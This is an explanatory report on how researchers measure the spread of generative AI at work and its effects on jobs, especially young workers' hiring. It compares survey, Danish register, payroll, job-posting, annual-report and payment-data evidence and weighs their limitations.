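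*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that 33.3 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024. The share slipped to 31.0 percent that November and has risen every quarter since, reaching 45.2 percent in May 2026. Each round surveys about 3,500 workers, so the sampling error is a little under two percentage points either way, which could explain the dip but not the rise. However, one of three surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows recorded a recent fall in use at work.

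Far fewer workers use generative AI every day than use it at all. In November 2025, 40.7 percent used it for their jobs, 35.2 percent had done so in the previous week, and 12 percent used it daily. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026 and found 50 percent using AI at all, including those who use it only occasionally during the year, and 13 percent using it daily. Gallup's figure for any use was about seven points above that of the Real-Time Population Survey for the same month, but the two surveys' figures for daily use are only a point apart. Daily use is probably the more reliable number to follow, because "do you use it every day?" is less open to interpretation than "do you use it at all?"

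The time that workers spend with AI has grown mostly because more of them use it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in 2024 to 6.3 percent in the spring of 2026, and infers that existing users have come to rely on it more. But Bick and colleagues also track how many hours a week the average user spends with AI at work, and that figure has been flat since November 2024. The average could hide some increase among long-standing users if newcomers start with only light use.

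### Widespread but shallow

To find out which work AI does, Bick and colleagues used a Labor Department database that lists about 2,000 detailed tasks and rates how important each one is in each occupation. The full list was too long for a survey, so each worker gave an occupation and saw its ten most important tasks. Workers marked the tasks they performed, and those who used AI marked the ones it regularly helped with. The survey covered almost 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

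In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI, but use exceeded 70 percent in only about one occupation in six. Rates were much lower for single tasks. Use among the people who performed a task exceeded 50 percent for fewer than 3 percent of tasks. The highest rate was 61.3 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, and no one reported using AI to drive a truck or to collect specimens from patients. The researchers describe use as "widespread but shallow," which also fits the figures on hours and daily use.

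A simple formula in the same paper shows why shallow use limits the effect on the economy:

productivity gain = sum over all tasks of (ω × a × g)

Here ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them. Preparing research reports is one of the tasks with the most AI users, and about 61 percent of the people who do it use AI for it. If this task is 2 percent of all work and AI makes its users 30 percent more productive at it, the gain to the whole economy is 0.02 × 0.61 × 0.30, or less than 0.4 percent.

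By workers' own estimates, AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the spring of 2026, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. This is several times the productivity gain that executives reported, which averaged 0.29 percent over three years. Workers may overestimate the time they save. But both figures could also be right, since saved time adds to a firm's output only if workers use it to produce something else.

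A job's tasks only moderately predict whether the person doing it uses AI. Researchers' scores for how "exposed" each occupation is to AI explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use across occupations, depending on the score. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary for general readers by the same economists, gives the example of medical secretaries. One prediction was that 61 percent of them would use AI, but only 16.8 percent do, perhaps because they handle sensitive records. Special education teachers work largely face to face, yet 70.9 percent use it, about double the prediction.

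Experience seems to matter more. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and those whose main tasks suit it are also more likely to use it outside work. Bick and colleagues suggest that people need to put effort into learning to use AI only once, after which each further use takes little effort. In that case, workers should keep using AI for more of their tasks for some time after the share of workers who use it has levelled off. Enthusiasm could also explain part of this pattern, because people who started early may be those who would have used AI heavily anyway.

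## Administrative records from Denmark and the United States

Workers can misjudge how much time AI saves them, and executives can misjudge its effect on their workforce. Administrative records avoid both problems because employers report wages and jobs to the tax office or a payroll company regardless of what they think of AI. Denmark's records are among the most complete. Its register of employees lists the monthly earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job in the country since 2008. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can match each job to the worker's age, education and wealth and to the employer's accounts.

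American researchers have more limited data. The government's records of hires and earnings cover most jobs but classify workers by industry, not occupation. The payroll company ADP records job titles, but only for the staff of its client firms.

None of these records has a field for AI, so researchers either survey people and match their answers to the records, or guess from a person's occupation or industry. The main Danish studies use surveys and the main American ones guess, and the results conflict on whether AI has reduced employment among young people.

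### Danish workers who use chatbots

Statistics Denmark can send surveys to every Dane's digital mailbox. The most detailed study to use this system first appeared in May 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). In late 2023 and again in late 2024, the economists invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots could save time, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers in the 2024 round. Statistics Denmark then matched the answers to each person's pay and hours before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

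The study compares changes, a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in users' earnings) − (change in comparable non-users' earnings)

Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. Once the researchers subtracted this earlier difference, the estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero.

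The first version ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent, according to a news report quoted by FlowingData (2025). The revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), uses records up to December 2024. Its confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction, and those for single months exclude effects larger than 3 percent. The estimates still centre on zero, so the wider bound does not indicate that an effect has appeared. The researchers also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or who reported saving more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

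Workers' tasks did change, though administrative records don't show it. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. About a third of these new tasks consisted of checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring their students' use of it.

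The records did show that users had switched occupations more often than non-users, and that the earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But most of those other Danes had presumably stayed in their occupations, and people often change jobs for better pay. To tell whether AI contributed, we would need to compare these users with non-users who also switched.

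A survey of people in work can also miss anyone who has already lost a job to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared whole workplaces, including former employees. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change relative to the others, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2 percent. The share of young workers did not change relative to the others either, and the estimates rule out effects larger than a third of a percentage point.

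That second result matters because young people's share of employment did fall in Denmark, by about 0.6 points from a base of about 8 percent. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbots. If all of them had seen the largest decline the estimates allow, 0.33 points, they would account for 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the fall.

The workplace comparison is between more and less AI use, with no group that went without it, because 41 percent of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that offered no encouragement, chatbot licence or training. The comparison would also miss any hiring freeze that adopters and non-adopters imposed to a similar extent because they expected AI to replace staff. And because the study covers only chatbots, it is a poor guide to what happens when firms delegate work to AI agents.

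### Danish firms that adopt AI

In *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of Denmark's central bank reached a different result using a government technology survey of firms instead of a survey of workers. They linked about 4,000 firms' answers with monthly employment records, then compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that had never adopted it. Within two years, employment at the adopters was about 8 percent below its earlier trend. The shortfall was concentrated among people under 30 and the highly educated, and it came from reduced hiring, not more departures. Average wages did not change.

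Adopters could be below trend without having cut any jobs. A firm that had been growing by 4 percent a year and then stopped would be about 8 percent below its trend two years later. The result therefore depends on whether adopters would have kept growing at their old pace, which is doubtful if they had expanded unusually fast before 2023. The two groups moved in parallel until then, but much of that similarity is automatic because the researchers had already removed each firm's own trend from the data.

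The two studies also define adoption differently. Bonin and colleagues count a firm as an adopter if it reported using AI in 2023, while Humlum and Vestergaard ask whether workers in 11 occupations felt encouraged to use chatbots in late 2024. The first definition may pick out firms that had built AI into their operations. If so, both results could be right, and AI would affect hiring only at such firms. The BTOS gives some support for this, since it found that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to report falling employment.

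Even if the 8 percent is right, it has not shown up in Danish employment as a whole. Firms that never adopted AI grew, and young workers' employment has not clearly diverged from that of older workers. The researchers suggest that AI is spreading slowly enough, compared with ordinary job turnover, for people to find work elsewhere. The same cuts would be harder to absorb if most firms made them at once.

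Denmark is a useful early case because 42 percent of its firms used AI in 2025, against 20 percent across the European Union. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) studied which Danish firms use AI. They surveyed private firms with at least five employees in 2023 and 2024, and matched the 2,326 and 1,907 responses to records of each firm's workforce in 2022. Because they used earlier workforce records, hiring prompted by AI cannot explain the results.

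Firms with many university graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely to use core AI, the study's term for a group of technologies that includes machine learning and machine vision, while firms with many graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. Core AI usually requires data systems and specialists, so a rapid rise in generative AI is weak evidence of how fast core AI is spreading.

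Larger and more digitally advanced firms were more likely to adopt both kinds, and they used more AI technologies once they had started. Employees' education mainly predicted whether a firm adopted AI at all.

### Exposure and adoption

Without a survey, researchers have to rely on exposure scores, which rate how far AI could do or speed up the tasks in each occupation. These scores don't measure adoption, which is whether anyone in the job uses AI. Calder's purchasing clerks would have had the same score before any of them had opened a chatbot and after an agent had taken over most of their ordering.

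Pulito and colleagues tested how well different scores predict which Danish firms use AI. Scores based on AI's performance on benchmark tests did better than those based on patents or on language models alone. The language-model scores may have done badly partly because much of the AI in the survey was not a language model. Still, the choice of score can affect what a study finds.

The best-known study based on exposure is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows full-time employees at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover 3.5 to 5 million people a month. The economists divide occupations into five groups by exposure and compare employment in each group by age.

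Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly diverged.

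The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. It is concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to Anthropic's chatbot Claude instead of working through them with it. That concentration is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump in office hiring would not obviously affect those occupations more than others.

Total employment at the firms still rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their numbers barely affects the total.

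The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the figures every month. In its October 2026 edition, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen over the past year by 5.4 percent for young women and 3.1 percent for young men. In the least exposed fifth, it had fallen by 3.6 percent for young women and risen by 1.1 percent for young men. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by 1.8 points for women and 4.2 for men, compared with yearly averages of 5.8 and 5.2 points since ChatGPT's release. The gap may now be widening more slowly, though the least exposed group is small and its figures could be erratic.

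Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot check whether the firms that hired fewer young people had adopted AI. ADP's data conceal the firms' identities, so they cannot be linked to evidence such as job postings that mention AI. Instead, the researchers grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states with the heaviest use. But states differ in many other ways, including how many technology firms they have.

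### Other explanations for the gap

The payroll study describes its results as correlations and tests several other explanations. One test compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
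|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged. Rates are an obvious possible cause because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But the most sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could understate the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

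The gap remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so a slump in technology hiring cannot account for much of it either. Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work explained much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they still find the link when they apply the same method to payroll data. They also find it in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

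Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and the remaining estimate is compatible with no gap. The paper argues that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes some of AI's effect. A gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, which suggests that education doesn't explain all of it. But no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few cases that could separate the effects of AI and education.

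The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. The other 17 came later and are hard to explain as a return to normal. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier part. The headline figure of 19 percent is measured from 2022, so it includes this earlier decline.

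ADP's clients also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in ADP's data but only 2.2 points, and not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the government changed how it weights the survey. The 19 percent figure is therefore better evidence about office industries than about young workers in general.

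Government employment records do show a similar pattern. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady elsewhere. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring fell immediately after the release, which is hard to explain by adoption, since few firms in the BTOS used AI in production even ten months later. The timing would fit better if firms held off hiring because they expected AI to do the work, or if the cause was unrelated to AI.

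Studies that observe adoption directly also conflict. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard disagree with the central bank's researchers about whether adopters employ fewer young people. In the United States, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that entry-level employment rose 12 percent at the firms that spent most on AI. Fewer young people are getting jobs exposed to AI, at least in office industries, but it is not yet clear how much of this is due to firms using AI, so the widening gap in the payroll data is a poor measure of how fast AI is spreading.

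### An earlier generation of AI in factories

Effects that are small in the first two years may grow later. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable at first. They accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others. Economists call this dip and later rise a J-curve.

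The early losses were worst at older businesses. About a third of the losses at older plants came from abandoning structured management practices, the routines a plant uses to monitor and run production. Such a plant would have to rebuild those routines as well as switch off the software to go back, so its use of AI is harder to reverse than a chatbot subscription. The later gains are less certain than the early losses because the data cover them only at firms that survived.

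## Job postings and company documents

Firms often mention AI in the texts they publish, unlike in tax and payroll records. Job advertisements and annual reports are especially useful because they are dated and go back to well before ChatGPT, so researchers can estimate when each firm started using AI without asking anyone. But firms write these texts to attract applicants and investors, and have no reason to list the software their staff use.

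### From vacancy to data point

Researchers usually get the postings from a data company. Lightcast, one of the main suppliers, gathers them from more than 220,000 websites and has over 435 million American postings since 2010, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Software then searches each posting for AI skills. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) counts a posting as an AI job if it names at least one skill on Lightcast's list, which the company updates every year. Next, researchers assign each posting to an employer, which is difficult because recruitment agencies advertise on behalf of other firms. Finally, they call a firm an adopter from the date of its first AI posting.

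Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use job postings to identify firms that adopted generative AI. They searched 198.8 million postings from 281,111 American firms, dated September 2021 to March 2025, for terms such as "ChatGPT", "prompt engineering" and "Claude". One keyword is weak evidence, since "Claude", for example, is also a first name. They therefore had a language model read the 603,152 matching postings and keep only those seeking someone to build generative AI into a firm's work, a role they call a "GenAI integrator". This left 131,845 postings, about one match in five, from 10,433 firms, which the study counts as adopters.

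Job postings would not have identified Calder Fittings as an adopter when it bought its chatbot licence. Although 120 of its employees then used AI every week, they didn't need a specialist to help them, so the firm's advertisements for drivers and warehouse staff never mentioned AI. Suppose Harrow Couriers, another invented firm, uses no AI but advertises for a dispatcher to join its "AI-driven logistics team". A keyword search would count Harrow as an adopter from that day. The language model would probably not count Harrow, since a dispatcher doesn't integrate AI, but it would also miss Calder. If Calder later advertises for an analyst to look after its ordering agent, the data will show it adopting AI more than a year too late.

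Most adopters are probably like Calder, since hardly any of the AI-using firms in the BTOS supplement had hired people with AI skills. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), which uses Lightcast's labels for generative AI skills, acknowledges that job postings miss some use by individual workers but argues that postings probably reflect a firm's official policy.

Firms like Harrow are common too. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that roughly a quarter of postings mentioning AI gave little context for how the job would use it. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the same research found that employers in services and health care used AI mainly in hiring. A hospital could therefore count as an adopter because it uses AI to screen job applicants, even if none of its doctors or nurses use AI.

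Counting a firm as an adopter if even one of its postings mentions AI also makes firms that post many jobs more likely to qualify. Suppose that every posting from every firm has a 1 percent chance of mentioning AI. A firm with five postings then has about a 5 percent chance of being counted as an adopter, and a firm with 500 has about a 99 percent chance. When Indeed Hiring Lab ranked American firms by their number of postings in 2025, it found AI mentions at 1.3 percent of firms in the bottom third, 11.1 percent in the top third and 49.9 percent in the top 1 percent. Large firms do use AI more, but some of this rise occurs simply because they post more jobs. In the BTOS, where each firm fills in one form, the largest firms are less than twice as likely to use AI as the smallest.

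### How fast AI is spreading in postings

Indeed found that 5.7 percent of American firms had at least one job posting that mentioned AI in November 2025, up from about 2 percent in 2018. The BTOS rate of AI use that month was 17.3 percent. Indeed attributes part of the gap to its narrow focus on hiring, since a firm can use AI in everyday software without seeking workers who know about AI.

Most published figures give the share of postings instead of the share of firms. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, 2.5 percent of American postings named an AI skill in 2025, up 55 percent in one year, according to Interview Query's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index*. The job site Indeed, which searches for a broader set of words, put the share at 4.2 percent at the end of 2025 and 5.4 percent by April 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026).

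The share of job postings that mention AI can change for reasons unrelated to how many firms use it. If 4 in every 100 postings mention AI and employers cut all their other postings by a fifth, the share rises to about 5 percent with no new AI postings. The share can also fall while AI use is growing. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that it peaked in early 2022, dropped as employers hired fewer machine learning specialists, and began to recover only in mid-2023, when ChatGPT had already been spreading for more than half a year.

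Hosseini and Lichtinger's data show a sudden jump followed by a plateau. Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator vacancy. The monthly number reached 456 in August 2023, stayed around 400 until the end of 2024 and rose to 574 in March 2025. At about 400 new firms a month, the cumulative total rises in a straight line, whereas the early part of an S-curve should get steeper. But a weak market for technology staff could keep the monthly number steady even if adoption was accelerating.

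Postings that mention "agentic AI" have grown faster than any of these. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* counts nearly 90,000 of them in the United States in 2025, up more than 280 percent in a year. These postings indicate growing interest in delegating work to AI, but they don't measure how much delegation takes place.

### Studies from before ChatGPT

Postings were a better guide to adoption in the 2010s, when a firm that wanted to use AI often had to employ people who could build it. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) used postings from 2010 to 2018 to identify workplaces whose tasks were suited to AI. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, these workplaces hired less, but any effect on whole occupations or industries was too small to detect.

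*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measures how much firms invested in AI by combining 180 million job postings with the job histories of 535 million people. Firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by developing new products. This result and the earlier study's can both be right, because the earlier study measures exposure to AI rather than investment in it.

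### Junior jobs at firms that recruit integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger matched their postings to employment histories from LinkedIn profiles, which the data company Revelio Labs sorts by seniority. The 10,433 adopters accounted for 3.7 percent of the firms but 16 percent of the jobs. They averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and more than half were in professional services or information.

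Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed the same path from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9 percent lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment showed no such drop. The cause was mostly reduced hiring, as in the Danish central bank's study and the American payroll data. Junior staff at adopters became less likely to leave.

Juniors made up about 41 percent of the adopters' workforce, and adopters accounted for about 16 percent of all jobs in the sample. A 9 percent fall in the number of juniors at adopters would therefore equal roughly 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample (0.09 × 0.41 × 0.16), which would be hard to notice in national statistics.

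Two more results connect the fall to AI. At adopters, junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed, while senior employment in the same occupations kept growing. The economists also extracted the tasks from 355,013 postings and found that tasks suited to AI became rarer in adopters' junior vacancies but not in their senior ones. The estimate for junior vacancies alone was only marginally significant.

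The timing is a problem for the AI explanation. The gap opened in the first quarter of 2023, when, at 30 firms a month, only about 500 of the eventual 10,433 adopters had advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. If so, junior employment at firms that advertised late should have fallen before their first advertisement. But when the economists compared all adopters relative to the date of that advertisement, they found no such fall on average in the preceding two years. Junior employment began to drop about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8 percent lower after two years. The gap in early 2023 could have come mainly from firms that advertised that year, which would fit both results.

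Another difficulty is that the study uses hiring both to define adoption and to measure its effect. A firm that decides for unrelated reasons to recruit experienced technical staff instead of graduates is more likely to post an integrator vacancy, and it will also have fewer juniors. The result holds when the economists compare firms within the same industry, and they find no sign that adopters' junior staff were more sensitive to interest rates. These checks rule out some other explanations, but they cannot rule out a change of strategy within a single firm.

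Firms like Calder probably bias the result in the other direction, because they are counted in the comparison group. If a quarter of the firms counted as non-adopters had quietly adopted AI, with the same effect on junior jobs, a true fall of 12 percent would appear as 9 percent. This calculation assumes that buying a chatbot affects hiring as much as building AI into the business does, and the Danish evidence on chatbots gives reason to doubt that.

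Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, compared postings across occupations and found that junior vacancies fell more than senior ones in exposed occupations. But the gap opened in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and did not widen abruptly at its release. Differences in how suitable jobs were for remote work accounted for the effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT. This is a serious challenge to studies that rely on exposure. It is weaker against Hosseini and Lichtinger because their adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends until the end of 2022, though adopters may also have more remote staff than other firms in their industry.

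Kharazian and colleagues found that entry-level employment rose at the firms that spent most on AI, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the 9 percent figure. Both studies get their employment data from Revelio Labs and use the same two seniority levels for junior staff, so the disagreement must come from their samples of firms, their definitions of adoption or their comparison groups. Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters with firms that adopted later, because adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted. Until someone applies both definitions of adoption to the same firms, the 9 percent figure is best read as describing only companies that recruit AI integrators, not all companies that use AI.

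### What large companies tell investors

Listed American companies must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to rate how deeply AI is built into the companies in the S&P 500 index. Software extracted every paragraph containing an AI keyword, and the language model GPT-5-mini scored each company from 1 to 5 for each year from 2016 to 2025. The researchers checked samples of the scores by hand.

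| Score | What the report describes | Example | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No use of AI by the company itself | Everest mentions AI only in connection with new regulation | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| 2 | Exploring AI or taking early steps | Best Buy trains employees in AI | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes | Fiserv uses AI in customer service and against fraud | 21.9% | 45.2% |
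| 4 | AI in full production, with expected financial results | FedEx links AI to its efficiency programme | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and embedded across the business | Meta uses AI in ranking, advertising and product development | 3.1% | 11.4% |

The study's main figure is the share of companies that received either of the top two scores. By that measure, AI adoption rose from 5 percent of the companies in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure includes about 11 percent that had built AI deeply into their business processes and another 10 percent that used it to produce goods or deliver services.

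The adoption share depends heavily on the cut-off. Yu and colleagues label a score of 3 the "pilot phase", but Fiserv's report describes AI already in ordinary use. Counting 3 as adoption too raises the share to 27 percent in 2022 and 67 percent in 2025. The share under this looser cut-off is closer to a measure of breadth and the share under the stricter one is closer to a measure of depth, though neither measures delegation.

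Technology companies account for two thirds of those with the top score, and some may have received it because they sell to the AI industry. The score of Amphenol, which makes electronic connectors, rose from 1 in 2023 to 5 in 2025, probably because the data centres that run AI need its products. Companies outside technology and finance are a better guide to how AI is spreading through the rest of the economy, and the share of them with the top score rose from 1.0 to 5.7 percent in three years.

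Scores for individual companies are erratic. Best Buy received 3, 2, 1 and 3 in the four years from 2022. Tyson Foods fell from 4 in 2023 to 1 in 2024, more likely because it rewrote its report than because it dismantled its AI. Netflix scored 1 every year, although it has long used machine learning to recommend films. Random errors mostly cancel out across 500 companies, so the average is more reliable than any single score.

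A general shift in how companies talk about AI would not cancel out. Yu and colleagues chose the 10-K because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in it. This deters companies from making up AI projects, but they can still describe a small project truthfully and at length. That emphasis can raise a company's score, because the top score requires AI to be central to strategy. Investors also reward emphasis on AI. The study cites the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose more than 600 percent after it announced that it would become "NewBird AI". If exaggerating one's use of AI, often called "AI washing", became more common after 2022, part of the fourfold rise is a change in language.

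The researchers checked the scores by comparing industry averages with other sources, and found a correlation of 0.76 with the BTOS and 0.87 with payment records for 2025. The scores rank industries in much the same order as evidence that does not depend on annual reports. But the ranking would be the same if every industry exaggerated to the same degree, so the check does little to confirm the level or speed of adoption.

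### Company websites

Small firms rarely file public reports of this kind, and many seldom advertise jobs, but most have a website. Castellacci cites two European studies that use these websites: Calvino and colleagues (2022), for the OECD, and Dahlke and colleagues (2024). Much as with postings, software downloads the text of each site, and a classifier looks for signs that the firm uses AI. Dahlke and colleagues used their data to study whether AI spreads between firms by contact, as Mansfield's model of imitation assumes.

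Websites cover far more firms than annual reports do, but they are mostly advertising, and their claims aren't subject to anything comparable to securities law. Firms also tend to describe what they sell and leave out how they run their offices. Calder's customers want to know about pipe fittings, so the company would have no reason to mention on its site an agent that places 900 orders a month.

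Public bodies leave a fuller record than private firms, for which no inventory of AI applications exists. US federal agencies publish one, and Castellacci, who analyses its 3,611 entries, regards it as close to a complete count. Each entry describes one application, so a reader can tell a staff chatbot from a system that helps decide claims.

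## Payment records

Payment records are harder to exaggerate than claims about AI use in an annual report, because they show what a company actually spent. Banks and card companies record the date and amount of each payment, so researchers can see when a firm first paid an AI supplier, how much it has spent since and whether it has stopped. Two American organizations use these records to calculate adoption rates. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption among its business customers. The JPMorganChase Institute, the bank's research arm, has studied small businesses with accounts at Chase.

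### From receipts to an adoption rate

The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp's software identifies AI purchases from merchant names and the items listed on receipts and bills. A firm counts as an adopter in any month it pays any amount for an AI product or service. By this measure, 55.9 percent of Ramp's customers used AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), puts the October share at 56.8 percent.

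| Ramp customers | Share paying for AI in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large businesses | 65.7% |
| Medium-sized businesses | 62.5% |
| Small businesses | 50.0% |
| Information | 79.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% |
| Construction | 43.2% |
| Health care | 42.5% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 33.0% |
| Paying Anthropic | 43.8% |
| Paying OpenAI | 40.6% |
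| Paying xAI | 4.1% |

Calder Fittings would have entered this index when its managers bought the chatbot licence, and it would have stayed there even if nobody had opened an account. Because the rule covers one month at a time, a firm that pays for a year in advance could also be missing from the index for the other 11 months.

The figures for single suppliers depend heavily on Ramp's methods. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put OpenAI's share at 32.3 percent in April 2026. Ramp then changed how it tracks suppliers, and its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gave OpenAI 39.5 percent and described that as flat, so the new method must account for most of the seven-point difference. The overall rate seems to depend less on Ramp's methods. The current index implies a rate of 43.8 percent for September 2025, the same figure that Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025)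 reported at the time.

The trend is less certain than it looks, because Ramp's customer base has grown so much. The first edition (Ramp, 2025), published that April, covered about 30,000 businesses. If newer customers are more likely to buy AI than older ones, the rate rises even when no firm changes what it buys. A separate rate for a fixed set of firms would show how much of the rise comes from new customers.

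### Why Ramp's rate is so high

The BTOS rate in early October 2026 was 24.6 percent, less than half of Ramp's rate. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributed the gap to the survey's old question about producing goods or services, and the Bureau had found in its own test interviews that the wording confused people. But the broader question closed only a small part of the gap. In March 2026, months after the change, Ramp's *Spring 2026 business spending report* (2026) still put adoption at 50.4 percent, compared with the Bureau's 18.9 percent.

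Ramp's mix of industries cannot explain the gap. Even its hotels and restaurants, at 33.0 percent, are above the BTOS rate for all American firms, so no reweighting of the industries in the table would bring the total down to 24.6 percent. Size cannot explain it either, since half of Ramp's small businesses pay for AI. Ramp's customers must therefore differ from other firms of the same size and in the same industry. A builder who manages expenses with Ramp's software already buys new software, and is probably more open to AI than one who keeps paper receipts.

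The best test of why Ramp's rate is high is a comparison with other payment data. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) reports that 8.9 percent of construction firms had ever paid for AI by December 2025. On Ramp, 43.2 percent of construction firms paid for it in September 2026 alone. Some of that gap reflects growth, and some reflects the very small firms in the bank's sample, many of which have no employees. The bank may also miss subscriptions that owners put on another company's card. Still, a nearly fivefold difference between two sources that both count payments suggests that Ramp's high rate is due more to its customers than to any flaw in surveys.

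People who quote the index easily forget that it covers only businesses on Ramp. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September.

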